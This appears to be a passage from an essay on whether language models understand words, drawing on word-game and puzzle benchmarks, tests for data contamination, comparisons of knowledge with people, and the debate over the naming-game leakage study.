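| Relations of meaning | FOLLOWERS, LEMMINGS, PUPPETS, SHEEP (conformists) | 1,045 |
| Facts about the world | GLOBE, MIRROR, POST, SUN (newspapers) | 266 |
| Fixed phrases | Phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts | 168 |
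| Features or settings in common | MARS, STRAWBERRY (things that are red) | 137 |
| Form and meaning together | BOOK, GRAM, IN, TUBE (endings of social media names) | 92 |
| Sound, spelling or word structure | ANSWER, TWO, WRIST, WRONG (silent W) | 44 |

Models did fairly well when words were linked by meaning, and badly when the link was a fixed phrase, a fact, or a combination of form and meaning. The weakness on facts is surprising, since models are trained on far more facts than any player knows, but a good score also requires connecting the right fact to the word on the grid. For example, a player who sees only GLOBE has to think of the *Boston Globe*, and training on text about the newspaper doesn't guarantee this.

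In *NYT-Connections*, Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami (2025) tested six models on 358 puzzles, with one attempt, several attempts without hints, and several attempts with hints. They chose Connections because a player's first idea is often wrong, and they describe models as "System-1 thinkers", after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Even the best models, such as GPT-4, scored nearly 30% below people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or taking the most common of several answers, helped less as the puzzles got harder.

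### How far the 2024 verdict has been overtaken

Stony Brook University's *New York Times Connections Game Defeats the Best AI Models* announced the 18% result on 1 November 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, was already much better at the game, and o1 followed in December.

The scores come from a benchmark that a software entrepreneur, LechMazur, started with 267 puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo led that version with a score of 31.0, which includes some credit for partly solved grids. He later extended the benchmark to 436 puzzles, for which *nyt-connections* reports scores of 25.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.1 for o1-preview and 90.7 for o1. The test was then too easy for the best models, so in February 2025 he added up to four extra words that fit none of the groups. These words prevent a player who has found three groups from getting the fourth by elimination, as in the original game.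 By April 2025, o1-pro was leading the extended version with 82.5.

He also had nine models play under the newspaper's rules, with feedback and a limited number of mistakes. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the average human player won about 71% of games, and o1 won 98.9%. Some people won every game. The human average is probably higher than the general public's would be, because it comes from people who choose to play Connections. In June 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had scored 92.7 on a Connections table for older models.

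Models are therefore no longer far behind people at Connections, and the game doesn't seem to expose a lasting weakness in how they reason, despite what the 2024 studies suggested. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model from the same pre-trained network as its V3 model, but gave R1 much more training in written reasoning. On the extended puzzles, V3 scored 15.1 and R1 scored 38.6. Since the two had the same pre-training, R1's lead probably comes mostly from using what it knew more carefully, for example by noticing that a tempting group leaves other words with no group to join.

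### Using dates to test for recall

Solutions to Connections appear online every day, so lechmazur checked for recall by scoring the newest 100 puzzles separately:

| Model | All 651 puzzles | Newest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| o1 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.2 | 18.8 |

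One puzzle comes out each day, so the newest 100 date from about mid-December 2024 to late March 2025, after the release of o1. The model can't have memorised their solutions, yet it did almost as well on them, which is good evidence that it wasn't recalling whole answers. It could still have recalled parts of them, since a setter may use a similar group, such as newspapers, in more than one puzzle.

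The lower scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret because, as lechmazur points out, the first Connections puzzles were easier. Even a model that recalled none of the answers could do worse on the new ones.

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. The best of nine models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles. There is no human score to compare this with, because the site records only that someone knew or found the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 66.7% of those posted after April 2026, by which time its training data had ended. The 10-point gap is only weak evidence of recall, because there were just 56 new puzzles and the standard error of the difference was about 8 points.

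Three models had drops of more than twice the standard error: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The training data of the last two ran into June 2026, so it could have included both the old and the new puzzles. Recall therefore doesn't explain their lower scores on the new puzzles, which may have been harder. In general, a steady score on new puzzles is stronger evidence against recall than a drop is for it.

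Sharma and colleagues also tested two models on 100 puzzles with pictures, then again without the pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 64.5% to 28.1%. If it had memorised the answers, it should have done better on old puzzles than on new ones even without the pictures, but it solved 25.5% of the oldest group and 31.6% of the newest. The newest group had only 20 puzzles, so this is a rough check.

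A good score on new puzzles still doesn't rule out that a model is relying on word associations. A program could take the association table from the Codenames example and, for any four words on the grid, look for a fifth word that goes with all of them. "Digs" would fit APARTMENT, INSULTS, LIKES and SHOVELS reasonably well. The program could then keep only the sets of groups that together use every word on the grid. The simple vector programs in the NYU study did poorly, but a program with better associations and a better search might do better.

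### Crosswords

Recall, association and search can be enough to score well at crosswords. In 2021, Matt Ginsberg's program Dr.Fill got the top score across the first seven puzzles of the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, with only three mistakes, according to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026). Few people would say that Dr.Fill understood the clues. Such programs list many possible answers to each clue, drawn partly from databases of old clues, and then look for the combination whose letters agree where the words cross. In American crosswords, every letter belongs to two words, so the crossings catch most errors.

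British cryptic crosswords are much harder to solve this way. Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, explains them with a clue he wrote himself: "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". It reads like a sentence about finance, but a solver has to split it into a definition and a set of instructions for spelling the answer:

1. "Note" gives MI, the third note of the sung scale.
2. "Aluminium" gives its chemical symbol, AL.
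3. "Invested in" means putting MI inside AL, which makes AMIL.
4. "Raised" means reversing it, since the answer runs down the grid. This gives LIMA.
5. "Capital" is the definition, and Lima is the capital of Peru.

A cryptic crossword solver who relies on association might think of a capital city with four letters, but ROME, OSLO and RIGA fit equally well. The crossing letters may not settle the choice, because 40% to 50% of the letters in each word aren't shared with another word. The solver also has to ignore the sense of "capital" that the rest of the sentence suggests. Choosing the right sense of a word when its context suggests another is part of functional understanding, though a model can also learn many of the conventions, such as AL for aluminium, from guides to cryptic clues.

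Hawking declared people the winners in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find* (July 2026). He gave three chatbots five clues from a notoriously difficult Australian crossword and marked their answers out of 50. ChatGPT got 27, Oreate got 21 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 7. Hawking gave himself 40 for solving four of the five. One answer was ATE UP, for "Wolfed". Claude offered EAT UP, which has the right letters but the wrong tense. A competent speaker should catch this error, so it counts slightly against Claude's functional understanding. But Hawking used only five clues and called his marks arbitrary, so the results can't support a general verdict.

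On 10 October 2026, Chatterjee's system Darmok took part in the Times Crossword Championship in London, outside the official standings. The year before, an earlier version had given up on one puzzle with a clue unsolved. In 2026, Darmok answered all 210 clues in seven puzzles correctly and was faster than every human competitor in each round. It finished the last puzzle in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds.

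Darmok sends each clue to three language models and accepts answers that have enough support from the models and from crossing letters. It then retries the other clues with the letters it has found, while a fourth model works on the whole grid. Most of these steps turned out to be safeguards against slow or failed connections. When Chatterjee later tested the fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own, it solved all seven puzzles perfectly in each of three attempts. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned nothing because they got stuck in loops or refused for safety reasons, but every grid they completed was correct.

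Recall explains very little of Darmok's accuracy. Between May and October 2026, Darmok solved 99.17% of the clues in 132 puzzles that appeared after its models' training data ended. It can also look up answers to old clues, but with this feature turned off, it solved only one fewer clue out of 463.

People still match Darmok's accuracy, at least on the easier rounds. In the qualifying round, 60 of the 113 human contestants also answered all 90 clues correctly, so Darmok's advantage over them was speed, which decides a tournament but has little to do with whether a solver understands the clues.

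### The board game Concept

*Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps in favour of people, in the board game Concept. The clue-giver may not speak and instead marks icons on a board that has 118 different ones. To suggest the Eiffel Tower, the clue-giver might mark "building" as the main category and "metal" as a detail, then use a second set of markers on "flag", "blue", "white" and "red" to show that the building is in France. The guesser has to work out which details belong together and why the clue-giver chose them.

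Gevers and Daelemans collected 100 English games, with 1,103 rounds in total, from an online platform. They gave seven models the human players' clues and asked the models to guess. In the static version, a model saw all the final clues at once and had ten guesses. In the dynamic version, it saw the clues in the same order as the human guessers, along with their wrong guesses.

People found the answer in 92% of rounds. The best model found it in 35% of rounds in the static version and 31% in the dynamic version. When the researchers left out rounds whose main clue was missing at the end, people found the answer in 93% of rounds, and the best models in 39% and 32%, respectively. Models often repeated a guess after being told it was wrong, or named something that wasn't a building when the main clue was "building". These errors are more informative than a low score because they contradict information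 the model had just received.

However, the comparison favours people in several ways. They could guess as often as they liked, and only 63% of the rounds ended within ten guesses, so 63% is a fairer figure to compare with the static scores. Several people could also guess in the same round, and the clue-giver responded to their mistakes, not the model's. Six of the models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, could reason for up to 1,000 tokens but sometimes used them all before answering.

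The models tested on Concept were also fairly weak. They didn't include o1, which by then had beaten the average player at Connections. Because written reasoning helped so much at Connections, the Concept result doesn't show how well today's leading models would do if they could write out enough reasoning before answering.

### Whether success should count if failure did

Samadarshi et al. and Loredo Lopez et al. presented the failures of 2024 mainly as evidence about reasoning. Anyone who went further that year and argued that a model can't grasp what words mean if it fails a game about their meanings has to account for the scores of o1 and GPT-6 Astra.

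Probability theory puts a limit on the options. Suppose that someone is undecided about whether a model has functional understanding and puts the chance at 50%. They think that a model with it would do well at Connections 90% of the time. They also think that a model without it would do well 60% of the time, through association and search. By Bayes' rule, their new estimates should be:

P(understanding, given failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

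P(understanding, given success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

In this example, failure lowers the estimate by 30 points and success raises it by only 10, so a sceptic can reasonably treat failure as the stronger evidence. But they can't count failure against understanding and give success no weight. If they now think a model without understanding would have done well 90% of the time, then by their own estimate success is equally likely with or without understanding, and neither success nor the failures of 2024 are evidence about whether the model understands.

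The failures were weak evidence about understanding words. The novices found fewer groups on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but nobody concluded that they didn't understand English. They were new to a tricky game and had one attempt at it. Claude sometimes lost points by repeating or leaving out words from the grid, which is a failure to follow instructions and could happen whether or not it knew what the words meant.

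The same standard applies to people who think models do understand. If they dismissed the low scores of 2024 because Connections tests an odd skill, they can't treat the high scores since then as strong support. The success of o1 also doesn't show that GPT-4o understood more than its score suggested, since they are different models, but it does refute the claim that no language model can play the game well.

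How much a success should count as evidence of understanding depends mostly on how likely a model is to succeed without it. Dr.Fill's results suggest that this likelihood is high for American crosswords. It is probably lower for cryptic crosswords, where finding a word that fits the definition often isn't enough. For Concept, sceptics and their opponents could still estimate that likelihood numerically before anyone tests the current models.

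## How much of the success is owed to wide knowledge

A language model might beat people at word games simply because it knows more words and facts than they do. Researchers can check whether it knows more by giving both the same knowledge tests. The results depend a good deal on which people they choose.

### Who the average person is

Intelligence tests come closest to describing a random adult, because psychologists set the scales by testing large, representative samples. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and compared their scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Eight models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension, which covers general knowledge, word definitions and questions such as how a kite and an aeroplane are alike.

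*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports human baselines for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers, who are paid small amounts to answer questions online, got 34.5% without special training, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 got 43.9%, so a model had already passed the average crowd worker in 2020. The paper's figure for experts, 89.8%, combines the scores of very strong candidates where exam results exist, such as 87% for medicine, with estimates for the other subjects. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, describe academic tests of this kind as saturated, meaning that models do too well for the scores to be informative.

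Ordinary participants can't add much even to a weak model's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people saw a model's answer to a multiple-choice question before giving their own. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now long out of date.

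Specialists are a much harder comparison. GPQA has 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions. The firm prints the two human figures beside this score, but they describe the full set and don't apply to the harder subset, which kept only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Still, no specialist is likely to match 96.3% across all three sciences.

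*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that future comparisons use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the model. None of the human scores for Connections, cryptic crosswords or Concept meets this standard, because they come from volunteers, enthusiasts and competitors. But in academic subjects, the choice of comparison group hardly matters any more, because the best models know more than a random adult, a crowd worker or a scientist working outside their own field.

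### Facts that models still get wrong

The lead is much less secure in popular culture. Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 openly available models, with up to 70 billion weights, on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Eighteen of the models scored below 50% on music, films, famous people and news.

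Five French speakers then answered questions on the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. The models scored higher than the people on the easy topics but lower on the hard ones. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while on the hard topics the models were close to guessing even at beginner level. The difference in knowledge is real, but the size of the human lead means little. Choosing topics by the models' worst scores favours people, and the models, which were small by current standards, had to pick an answer without writing out any reasoning.

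Models also assert things that are false. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 4,326 short questions with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined to answer only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly but declined 35%. When asked how confident they were, the models consistently overstated it. The scores are low partly because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI model responses got wrong. Some of the reference answers were also wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

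Nobody seems to have tested ordinary people on these questions from memory, but few would know about the Rosenblatt Award. The average person would probably score lower than GPT-4o and say "I don't know" far more often.

Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a similar test from October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the first version (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the new version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong and decline or partly answer the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54, with fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis reports that it gives a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it doesn't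 get right, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong.

The difference between these two models matters in word games because a clue-giver that detects a gap in its knowledge can choose another clue, while one with false information about a television series may mislead a well-informed partner.

### The argument from superior knowledge

The sceptic's argument runs like this:

1. A player with much wider knowledge can beat an average person at a word game without understanding words any better.
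2. Models have much wider knowledge than an average person.
3. So a model's victory over an average person is little evidence that it understands words better.

The second premise is true of the best models, with some exceptions for popular culture. Whether the first is true depends on the game. The argument also makes a model's losses more informative, because a lack of facts is unlikely to explain a loss to opponents with less knowledge.

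In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) observes that a developer can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master the game, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system uses its built-in knowledge and training data to acquire new skills.

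His definition uses the algorithmic complexity H(s) of a string s, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets t for free. Let S be the shortest program that plays a game well enough. Three fractions, each measured against H(S), describe how a learner arrives at that level:

- Priors, P, are the part of S that the learner's starting state already supplies: P = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S).
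- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training, added up over every step.
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the part of S still missing when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that was perfect on the training examples.

For a single task and a single course of training, the learner's intelligence is then

skill × G / (P + E)

The full formula averages this over possible courses of training and over many tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

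Suppose two players reach the same skill at a word game, counted as 1. The first starts with 30% of what the game requires, gets another 20% from practice and has to work out the remaining 50%, which gives 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. The second starts with 90%, gets 5% from practice and works out the last 5%, which gives 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. By Chollet's measure, the first player is 19 times as intelligent, though both play equally well.

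A language model looks more like the second player. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 85,000 years to read as much text as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. The sceptic's argument is the same whether that text counts as priors or as experience, since both are in the denominator. The formula explains why a raw comparison of scores is unfair, but we can't replace the invented numbers with real ones to calculate how unfair it is, because there is no general method for computing H.

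### Replies to the argument

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learns, not whether it understands what it has learned. A student who needs a hundred examples to grasp the word "mortgage" may end up understanding it as well as a student who needed two. So the formula could give a language model a very low score even if the model had full functional understanding of every word in Codenames. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, while accepting that efficient learning is one sign of it.

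Human experts also win through knowledge. A crossword champion knows thousands of short words that other people never use, and a doctor has read far more medicine than a patient has. People don't usually treat this as a reason to doubt that the doctor understands medicine. Chollet answers, in his discussion of chess, that nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with general abilities that would work on other things too. A chess program may have no such abilities, so its skill at chess is weaker evidence of them. This is a good reason to treat a champion and a machine differently when nothing else is known about the machine. It has less force for a language model that also writes code and answers questions about chemistry, because the champion's chess was supposed to indicate that kind of range.

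A more basic reply is that anyone who takes a word's meaning to be its use, or its role among other words, can't dismiss knowledge of that use as an unfair advantage. This reply works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. Knowing that "risk" can mean "bet" is part of understanding "risk", so a player who wins because of it has won by functional understanding. But knowing when a Carrie Underwood album went gold has little to do with understanding any word.

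The Wechsler test partly separates knowledge of facts from understanding of words. Its Information questions ask for facts, such as who the first American president was, while Vocabulary asks for definitions and Similarities asks what two things have in common. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that models were consistently better at Information than at the other two, and concluded that they are stronger at producing the right answer than at understanding and reasoning with concepts. This gives the sceptic some support. But the finding compares each model's scores with one another, and a total at the 98th percentile leaves little room for a poor score in Vocabulary or Similarities. Most of these models were probably better than the average young adult at defining words, and better still at recalling facts.

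Knowing how to use a word also requires more than being able to describe its use. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, which puts brackets first, but failed to follow it when it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Similarly, a model might define a word perfectly in Taboo and then misuse it.

### Tests that need little knowledge

If a model succeeds mostly because of its wide knowledge, its lead should shrink or disappear on puzzles that need little knowledge. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote such puzzles, with new rules, for *KOR-Bench* and called them "knowledge-orthogonal". *KORGym* (2025) formally defines them as puzzles whose rules are complete in themselves and in which background knowledge may help or hinder a player but isn't central to finding the answer. Ordinary Codenames doesn't qualify, because its clues depend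 on what the players know about the words.

*VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,168 picture puzzles that need only common sense, many of them from the logic section of the Chinese civil service examination. To measure knowledge separately, the researchers had GPT-4o list what a solver would have to know for 50 of the puzzles and for 50 questions from MMMU, a test of academic subjects with pictures, and then checked the lists. The puzzles needed 1.1 pieces of knowledge on average, and the MMMU questions needed 3.9. Many models had over 90% of the knowledge needed for the puzzles, but most had under 60% of the knowledge needed for MMMU.

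Seventy college-level volunteers each solved some of the puzzles without outside help. The table compares them with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the best total of any model. The first column of scores is for people at the 5th percentile, who did worse than 95% of the volunteers.

| Type of puzzle | People, 5th percentile | People, median | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a procedure | 68.1% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
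| Analogy | 25.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Deduction | 37.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Finding a rule from examples | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Spatial reasoning | 59.1% | 90.0% | 45.5% |
| All puzzles | 57.5% | 75.0% | 57.0% |

Song and colleagues' description of the models as doing worse than even the weakest people is true of the total scores but not of every category. o4-mini beat the median volunteer on analogies and came close on deduction. Compared with people, it did worst on spatial puzzles, so part of its trouble may have been seeing the pictures. We can infer little from poor vision about whether a model understands words. The year before, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had also found poor visual reasoning, with the models that could read images scoring between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles.

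The researchers also compared knowledge with scores across open models. The correlation was 0.8 on MMMU but only 0.4 on the puzzles, which suggests that extra knowledge helped less on the puzzles. Some of the difference is probably an artefact, because when nearly every model has nearly all the knowledge, knowledge varies too little to correlate strongly with scores.

These scores are from April 2025 and no longer support the view that models depend on knowledge to do well. Chollet's own series of tests uses abstract puzzles that assume only basic ideas about objects, numbers, space and goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the third version of the series.

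### Two radio puzzles

Word puzzles require knowledge, but it can be limited to what most adults know. The American radio network NPR has broadcast a weekly puzzle of this kind since 1987. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) collects 594 of them, and two of these show that knowledge can matter in very different ways.

In one puzzle, the player must find a common greeting from another country whose letters can be rearranged to spell the capital of a neighbouring country. The answer is "ni hao", which becomes Hanoi. A player who knows this Chinese greeting can find the answer in a minute by running through the capitals near China, but a player who has never come across it can't work it out, however clever they are. The player with wider knowledge wins here, which doesn't show who understands words better.

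The other asks for a seven-letter food that turns into two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place. Anyone who eats meat probably knows the answer:

1. The food is BRISKET.
2. Taking away the B leaves RISKET.
3. Putting the B back in fifth place gives RISKBET, which splits into RISK and BET.
4. The two are synonyms if both mean to stake something, as in risking or betting ten dollars.

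Every word in this puzzle is common, so having read millions of books is little help. The solver has to stop thinking of brisket as food and treat it as a row of letters, then find the sense in which "risk" means the same as "bet". In five of ten attempts, DeepSeek's R1 reached its limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing. A simple program could solve the puzzle with a list of foods, a dictionary and a thesaurus, so a correct answer would rule out superior knowledge as the reason for the success but wouldn't prove functional understanding.

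OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the whole collection, 61%, which may well be above the average person's score. A few hundred listeners typically send in the right answer, from an audience that may exceed three million, though most presumably never enter. The puzzles and their solutions are online, so models could have recalled some of them. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 19 newly written puzzles in the same style because researchers had already tested models on the old ones.

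In the most useful comparison in Wu and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 18% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 45% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge from training, both times, so wider knowledge can't account for the 27-point gain. Models that had failed to find an answer could also quickly explain why it was right once the researchers revealed it, which suggests that they often had the knowledge but couldn't find a way to use it.

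The sceptic can still say that written reasoning just gives a model time to try more foods until one works, which would be search, as in the program with the thesaurus. But the sceptic would then be conceding that knowing more than other players isn't enough to solve these puzzles, and the dispute would be about what the model does with knowledge that nearly everyone has.

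## Games whose rules the model already knows

Regular puzzle solvers know how the puzzles tend to work, as well as facts about food and capital cities. In the Connections study by Samadarshi and colleagues, regular players did far better than novices, although both groups knew English. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, since people who are bad at a puzzle tend to give it up, but experience with the game must account for a good part of it.

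A language model's training text includes rulebooks, reviews and forum threads in which players explain how to give a good clue, so it always starts with some knowledge of how to play. These pre-trained rules could explain why a model plays Codenames sensibly from the first move, but not how it finds a particular clue. To get from SCHOOL, SPELL and LION to "Hogwarts", the model needs association or functional understanding as well as the advice to look for a word that suits several of its team's words and none of the others.

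Rules learned in pre-training therefore explain the most when a game is nearly all strategy. Researchers have long argued about one such game, in which the words have no meaning.

### The naming game

In the naming game, players have to agree on a name with no one to choose it for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play it, usually 24 copies of one model. At each step, a program picked two players at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each player saw its own last five games, and the program shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter had an advantage from being listed first. The instructions described a game between two players and didn't mention the rest of the group.

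At first the players rarely chose the same letter, but one letter became more common and soon everyone was choosing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 reached agreement within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from 26 letters also agreed. No player could see the whole group or earned anything for group-wide agreement, so the researchers concluded that a convention had emerged spontaneously. They trace the set-up to Wittgenstein's account of how people come to share words through repeated interaction.

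The groups also tended to settle on certain letters. When the only choices were Q and M, individual Llama 3.1 models picked M in 50.8% of their first games, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss even over 10,000 trials. Yet groups of them tended to end up on M.

Finally, the researchers took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added players that always chose the other one. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one player in 48, with Llama 3) to 67% (with Llama 2). It took a larger share to overturn the convention when the group had agreed on its favourite letter.

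### The charge that the models had read the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One is that the simulation code narrows a player's options to the letter the player has just matched on. The code itself would then make later matches on that letter more likely, and we could learn little about the models from agreement. But the narrowing can't have been complete, because in the original results players occasionally dropped a letter straight after a success, and whole groups later abandoned letters they had agreed on.

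The other objection is more serious, because it would apply to almost any use of language models to simulate people. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the game resembled any known social science theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end up "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the players may have been reproducing published findings, and that their behaviour doesn't show whether they did this or formed a convention of their own.

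The models' answers clearly show knowledge of coordination games, but it is less clear that the models used it in the game, because the questions prompted them to look for an analogy and the original instructions didn't. The best move after a success also follows from the payoffs. Anyone told that matching earns 100 points and mismatching loses 50 can work out, without knowing any game theory, that a successful choice is worth repeating. The correct answer is therefore equally good evidence that a model followed the instructions and that it drew on the literature in its training data, so it doesn't favour leakage.

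### The authors' reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every response was that there were two players. When GPT-4.1 forecast how the game would converge, it also described two players settling on a choice and keeping it. Most published work on the naming game is about populations, so a model reciting that work should have described a population.

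They also argue that the "known" strategy would have prevented the result. In GPT-4.1's description, rational players lock in to their first successful choice. If one pair locks in to F and another to J, an F player who later meets a J player will lose 50 points, and neither will ever change.

This is correct, but it leaves the sceptic an easy repair. GPT-4.1's advice covered only what to do after a success, and a player might also know to switch after a failure. The models did behave this way. In its second game, Llama 3.1 repeated a letter that had worked 99.4% of the time and dropped one that had failed 97.3% of the time. So suppose that everyone follows the fuller rule strictly, keeping a letter after a match and taking the partner's letter after a mismatch:

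- When F meets F, both keep F.
- When F meets J, they swap, which leaves one F and one J.

Under the simpler rule, the number of players about to choose each letter never changes, so the group never agrees. The fuller rule also fails, which makes the reply's argument stronger than it was as originally presented. The group can agree only if players depart from the rule.

Llama 3.1 players departed from strict swapping more often when they held M. A player that had succeeded with Q and then met an M switched to M 93.6% of the time, while one that had succeeded with M and then met a Q switched to Q only 84.1% of the time, keeping M in the other 15.9%. When two such players meet, the expected number of M players afterwards is 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095, compared with exactly 1 under strict swapping, so M gains about one player for every ten such meetings. This bias is too small to notice in one player,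 but over hundreds of meetings it could move a whole group to M. Players with five games in memory may also count how often they have met each letter, which would speed up the shift.

Both sides are partly right. The group's behaviour wasn't in the training data, since the models couldn't have learned from any text to settle on M. But players that knew the usual strategy, followed it imperfectly and slightly preferred one letter would be enough to produce it, so the experiment doesn't show that any player understood what a convention is.

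The reply's other arguments vary in strength. One is that players following the known best strategy would never let a minority overturn a winning letter. That isn't obvious, because a player who thinks it has one partner, and sees that partner choosing M more and more often, has a good reason to choose M. A better argument comes from groups of Llama 3.1 that had agreed on the weaker letter. They drifted to the stronger one without any committed players pushing them, although every game had been earning them 100 points. Players repeating a memorised strategy would have kept the weaker letter. But switching was also a mistake, because the players lost points until the whole group had moved, so the result is evidence against recall but not evidence of understanding.

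### When earlier learning should count against a player

People also learn rules before they play, and nobody disqualifies a Codenames player for having read the rulebook or a chess player for having studied openings. Barrie and Törnberg mention research finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage.

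Whether it matters that a model already knows a game's rules depends on the claim. If someone claims that a group invented a convention unaided, it is a problem that the members had read about how groups do this, whether they are models or economics students. But having read the rules of Codenames doesn't weaken the claim that a player understands the words on the board. Chollet's measure of intelligence penalises earlier learning, but it isn't a measure of understanding.

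A narrower worry is that the training text may contain the moves as well as the rules. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Researchers have published a great deal about what people offer and reject. Flint Ashery and colleagues tried the game informally with models in early 2024, and most models, when asked, answered that they had based their choices on existing research. A model that copies published offers doesn't need to apply the rules, so a good score would reflect recall.

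Many chess beginners play the first few moves of an opening from memory, without knowing what the moves are for. A teacher can find this out by playing a move they haven't memorized. The same approach works for models. The tester changes a rule so that memorized moves become wrong, and tells the model everything it needs to work out the right ones.

### Chess with the pieces swapped

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, is the best-known test of this kind. They took tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption in each. In the chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to decide whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal.

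In ordinary chess, White can begin by moving a knight to f3, and millions of recorded games start that way. After the swap, the nearest knight stands on f1 and can't reach f3. It can jump to e3 or g3, which no knight can reach on the first move of an ordinary game. This is a good test because knights still move as they always have, so a player who knows how they move can find the legal moves from their new squares, while one who knows only which moves usually come first will get it wrong.

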